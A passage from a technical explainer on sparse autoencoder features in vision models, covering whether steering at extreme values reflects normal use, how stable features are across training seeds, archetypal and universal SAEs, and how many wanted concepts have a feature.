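The most striking demonstrations use values that never occur naturally. A ReLU can't output a negative number, so no picture could produce the negative activations that made LLaVA overlook the knives. Joseph and colleagues chose a strength of 150 because larger values had no further effect. This may be because CLIP rescales tokens to a standard size between steps. Suppose a token's ordinary content has length 20 and the feature's direction is at right angles to it. With the feature at 5, the combined vector has a cosine similarity of 0.24 to the feature's direction. At 150, the similarity is 0.99, so little of the token's ordinary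 content is left after rescaling.

So extreme steering may show only what the later layers do with an isolated direction. They might turn a pure pencil direction into the word "pencil" even if the feature, at its usual strength, hardly affects what LLaVA writes.

In language models, the effect of changing a feature can be misleading about what the feature represents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that fires on the word "primary". When strongly amplified, it makes the model repeat "school", apparently because that word often follows "primary". Naming the feature "school" would be a mistake, because the output reflects the word the model predicts next, not the word that activates the feature.

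Hoang and colleagues stayed within the normal range by deleting features of the language model Gemma 2 2B in many contexts where those features were naturally active. Few features changed the output in one consistent direction. Features linked to facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects than features linked to copying words from the prompt, probably because the effect of copying depends on which word is being copied. The effect of a visual feature for "three" might also vary, favouring "three corgis" for one picture and "a trio of singers" for another. A feature can therefore matter in normal use even when steering it has no simple effect.

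There is also evidence that steering a feature reveals something about its role in normal use. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Gemma 3 labeled features that were steered while it viewed a blank picture. These labels scored 67.5% on the test with generated pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Labels from top images did better, but Gemma 3 produced the steered labels without seeing any image that activates the feature. Steering with random directions of the same length did substantially worse, so the result doesn't come from the prompt or from disturbing the model in general. Labels from top images were more accurate, on most measures, when the steered labels agreed with them.

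In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) present the best test so far. They scale a feature's natural activation up or down only on the patches where it is strongest, add just that change to the original tokens, and turn the tokens back into a picture. The test can separate features whose top images look almost identical, such as one for whether a pattern is present and one for how dense it is.

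They then checked whether the edited pictures help predict normal activations. A language model saw examples for a feature and had to say which of two new photographs activated it more. The two photographs were similar overall but had very different activations. Guessing would give 50%:

| Examples shown | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
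| top images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| top images and edits | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| all three | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

Adding the edits helped in all twelve comparisons on two bird datasets and one car dataset, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. On ImageNet, they helped slightly for SigLIP 2 and hurt for DINOv3. The edits therefore contain some information about normal use, at least for fine details, but ordinary photographs with low activations helped more.

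On this evidence, a successful extreme edit is a good reason to think that a feature's direction means something to the later layers, and a weak reason to think that the feature plays that part on ordinary pictures. Several controls would help separate the two:

| Control | If the feature has this effect in normal use | If only extreme values have it |
|---|---|---|
| keep the activation within its natural range | a weaker form of the same effect | little or no effect |
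| delete the feature where it is naturally active | the concept weakens in the output | the output stays the same |
| raise it only on patches where it already fires, within that range | the concept becomes stronger | little or no effect |
| use the steered output to predict activations on new pictures | predictions beat guessing | predictions may be no better than guessing |

If deleting a feature has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because other features with similar directions may supply the same concept. Deleting these features one at a time and then together would show whether they substitute for one another. Each test also needs random directions of equal length as a control, to rule out effects that any disturbance would have.

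To test the "three of something" feature, one could start with pictures of two birds and raise the feature's activation to its average on real pictures of three birds. If the generator usually draws a third bird, the feature affects number at its normal strength. Deleting the feature from pictures of three birds should then make the count less reliable without changing the species or the background.

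## Whether the same features are found again

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Training the same kind of SAE on the same CLIP activations with different seeds will produce different dictionaries. If only one dictionary has a Border Terrier feature, the feature may be a product of that training run and not a part of CLIP.

Stability is the extent to which separately trained dictionaries contain the same features. Researchers measure it by changing the random seed or the training data.

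### Matching features by direction

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary might correspond to feature 3,051 in another. Researchers therefore pair each feature with exactly one feature in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity between directions. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing. For two dictionaries of $m$ features with directions $d_i$ and $d'_i$, all of length 1, stability is the average similarity under the best pairing $\pi$:

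$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Suppose the directions of two small dictionaries have these similarities:

| First dictionary | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border Terrier | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Norwich Terrier | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| lawn | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Both terrier features are closest to A, but only one can be matched to it. The best matching pairs the Norwich Terrier feature with A and the Border Terrier feature with B, for a stability of (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.95)/3, or 0.87.

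Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter test for single features. They match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

### Common features recur, rare ones often don't

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 vectors, changing only the random seed. The average stability was 0.16. But when they compared only the 512 features with the highest average activation in each dictionary, stability was 0.92. Those 512 features account for about 99% of all activation.

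These figures imply that the other 3,584 features have almost nothing in common across runs. The best pairing of the full dictionaries has a total similarity of about 655 (4,096 × 0.16), and the common features can supply about 471 of that (512 × 0.92). That leaves an average of at most 0.05 for each remaining feature. Many of these features hardly ever fire, so training probably moved them little from their random starting directions.

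Some rare features do have clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. The researchers give "red" and "two women" as examples of common features.

They also varied the training data across seven mixtures, from five images per caption to five captions per image. The mixture changed how many features were for images and how many were for text, but the most active features stayed similar. This evidence is weaker than the seed experiment's because it comes from two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries rather than a stability score.

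In language models, how often a feature fires is a less reliable guide to whether it will be found again. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on a small model, Pythia 160M, and found that about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. The features that fired most often appeared in all nine, but many unmatched features fired more often than shared ones. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The share of features in common was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

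### A breed feature compared with a dog feature

Average activation depends on how often a feature fires and how strongly. Suppose a dog feature and a Border Terrier feature each fire with strength 2 on every ImageNet picture of their concept. Since 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, the averages are about 0.24 for "dog" and 0.002 for "Border Terrier". If the pattern in SigLIP2 holds more widely, the dog feature is much more likely than the Border Terrier feature to reappear with a new seed. Instead of a Border Terrier feature, another run might have features for rough coats and folded ears, which together describe the same dogs.

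Absorption complicates this, because two dog features can point the same way and still respond to different images. A corgi feature may absorb the dog direction in one run, and a pug feature may do so in another. The two dog features would have a similarity close to 1, but the first would stay off for corgis and the second for pugs.

A symmetry feature would probably be rare too, so its absence from one dictionary means little. If each run had a 30% chance of producing one, three runs would all miss it 34% of the time, and ten runs 3% of the time.

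### More data and shared subspaces

More training data makes features more repeatable, at least in language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already near its final quality at 5 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features would recur.

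Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries would converge with enough data if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. The second condition may well be false. For example, one run could find four features at right angles, and another could find four different features that span the same four-dimensional space but have a similarity of at most 0.5 with any of the originals. Every feature would then fail the 0.7 threshold.

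Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gerasimov and colleagues in language models, where unstable features cluster in small subspaces that do recur. CLIP might likewise have a stable subspace for terriers that each SAE divides differently.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched features by what they do. Li deleted a feature from one layer of an image encoder, separately deleted its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. The error, summed over 500 images, is

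$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size would just pass. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings:

| Encoder and layer | Features | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
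| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so these rates aren't due to chance. Dictionary size seems to matter, because the 6,144-feature dictionary Li used to develop the test, for layer 11 of DINOv2, scored only 41%.

Features with similar directions did not always have similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7 still failed.

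Feature splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. If the second dictionary had split a feature into several, deleting those together should have had the same effect as deleting the original. Li tried groups of up to eight features and weighted combinations of the whole dictionary. For SigLIP, this raised the number of passing pairs from 1,057 to at most 1,104.

Li also checked whether matched features keep the same name, but could name fewer than one feature in ten using COCO's object labels. In the few pairs where both features had a name, the names were nearly always the same, even when the pair failed the test. For SigLIP, they were the same in all 12 named pairs that failed. Two features can therefore have the same name and still affect the model differently.

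### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to improve stability by restricting where features can point. An ordinary SAE can choose any direction. An archetypal SAE has to build each direction as a weighted average of real activations, so a point halfway between a typical corgi and a typical beagle is allowed, but one outside the range of the data is not. Because there are too many activations to average directly, k-means first summarises them as 32,000 typical points. With these points as the rows of $C$, the dictionary is

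$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ contains weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. $\Lambda$ is a small correction with a size limit, which gives the relaxed version, RA-SAE, enough freedom to reconstruct activations well. These are the results for DINOv2:

| Measure | TopK | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| stability across four runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| variation explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| accuracy on object collages | 81.4% | 94.5% |

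Each picture in the collage test combined four objects from a known set, such as different gems. The dictionary had as many features as the set had objects, and the score measured how accurately the best feature for each object detected it.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the claim about stability. In the published experiments, every run starts from the same k-means points, so the dictionaries are identical before training. They may agree at the end only because training didn't move them far apart.

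To test this, Brzozowski and Chung repeated the public example, which uses DINOv2's activations for pictures of rabbits. They measured the average distance between matched features, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity:

| SAE | Starting dictionaries | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary TopK | different | 0.433 |
| archetypal | identical | 0.243 |
| ordinary TopK | identical | 0.068 |

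With identical starting dictionaries, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, both types had different random starts. The distance fell to about 0.17 for the ordinary SAE and 0.35 for the archetypal one, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence.

Brzozowski and Chung used default settings, one category of image, and one layer of a small language model, so archetypal SAEs might still help in other settings. Their criticism also does not refute the collage results, although the k-means initialization could have contributed to those too. But a breed feature that recurs in two archetypal SAEs is weak evidence about the model unless the SAEs started from different dictionaries.

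### Universal SAEs

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for features shared by several models. They trained a single set of 6,144 features for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. Each training step encodes one model's activations and reconstructs the activations of all three from the result. A feature that helps with only one model does little to reduce the total error, so the training favours shared concepts.

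More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models. Because a feature could fire on 1% of patches in each model without ever firing on the same patches, the researchers also measured how often a feature fired in all three models at once. For the roughly 100 most important features, 50–80% of firings were joint. Across a larger set, the average was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ImageNet model and 34% for SigLIP.

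The published examples of shared features include yellow, curves, bolts and dog faces. Some features fired only for DINOv2, including several for converging lines and tilted views. The number of joint firings had a correlation of 0.63 with a feature's importance for reconstruction, partly because features that fire often tend to score higher on both measures.

Between 23% and 38% of the universal features matched a feature in an SAE trained on one model alone, with a similarity above 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the rest include concepts that SAEs miss when trained on each model separately. Some may lack a match only because SAE training is unstable, since two TopK SAEs for the same model can also differ in many of their features.

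### Wanted concepts without a feature

Researchers often start with a concept and look for its feature. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how often this search succeeds, using a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. CLIP-Dissect gave each feature one name from a list, and a concept counted as covered if at least one feature received its name:

| List of concepts | Concepts in the list | Covered |
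|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of labelled visual concepts | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM, related to ImageNet | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER, related to ImageNet | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The dictionary had more features than any list had concepts, so the missing concepts weren't simply due to a shortage of features. But the figures partly reflect the fact that each feature gets only one name. A feature for dogs can't be called both "dog" and "canine", so one of the two may count as missing. Many common English words also don't describe anything visible. On the other hand, CLIP-Dissect names every feature, however muddled, so some concepts counted as covered may not have a good feature.

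Even when a concept has a feature, that feature may not be useful. Only 19% of the features scored above average both for how well their name fitted and for how well steering them made LLaVA produce that name. About 39% were above average on the first measure and 44% on the second, so we would expect 17% to be above average on both if the measures were unrelated. How well a feature's name fits is therefore almost useless for predicting whether steering it will work.

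Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy, CB-SAE, keeps about 30,000 of the best features and adds a new one for each wanted concept that those features don't cover. Examples of added concepts are "mansion", "canine" and "trees". It seems unlikely that the original dictionary had nothing for trees, so this list probably includes some naming failures. Training adjusts the new features in three ways:

- They help restore the reconstruction quality lost by deleting features.
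- Each one learns to match CLIP's own judgement of how well its concept's name fits a picture.
- When the SAE reconstructs an activation, the new features have to recognise the same concepts in the result.

The average CLIP-Dissect score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and the average steering score on a white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. Most of this gain comes from deleting poor features, since the retained ones alone score 0.238 and 0.252. Steering worked for only some of the added concepts. Steering LLaVA with the mansion feature produced "mansion", but the canine feature produced "computer".

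The new features are trained on concept names, so they are more like linear probes than discovered features. Someone could request a symmetry feature, but it would be trained to copy how CLIP matches pictures to the word "symmetry", so it would be poor if CLIP matches them poorly.

### Real units or one useful description

Some researchers hope that SAEs can list the features a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose instead regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations, one of several that could serve. The two positions lead to different expectations:

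| Test | Features are units the model uses | Features are one useful description |
|---|---|---|
| train with a new seed | the same features return, given enough training | features return only where the data leave little choice |
| enlarge the dictionary | it keeps the old features and adds missing ones | it may divide the same activity differently |
| delete a matched feature | the effect is the same | the effect may differ |
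| look for a concept the model uses | a large enough dictionary has a feature for it | there may be no single feature for it |

Common features are stable, and become more stable with more data, which fits the first position. The second position better fits the findings that larger dictionaries overlap less and that many matched pairs have different effects. Low coverage also fits the second position, but only weakly, because a missing name doesn't prove that the model uses the concept or that the dictionary lacks it.

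Runs could find different features even if the model has a fixed set of real units, because each run may find only some of them. In that case, the share of features found in only one dictionary should approach zero as researchers train more dictionaries. With nine dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose found that this share was falling slowly, and the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero. Nine dictionaries are too few to settle the matter, but the trend is some evidence against a fixed set.

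Finding the same features in every run wouldn't prove that they are real units, because the sparsity penalty can favour mixing koalas with eucalyptus and so could produce the same mixed feature each time. Conversely, a yak feature that appears in only one dictionary may still describe a direction that CLIP uses.

A convincing test of a Border Terrier feature would be to train several SAEs from different random starts and check whether each has a feature that fires on the same pictures. Deleting each of these features should also change CLIP's output in the same way.
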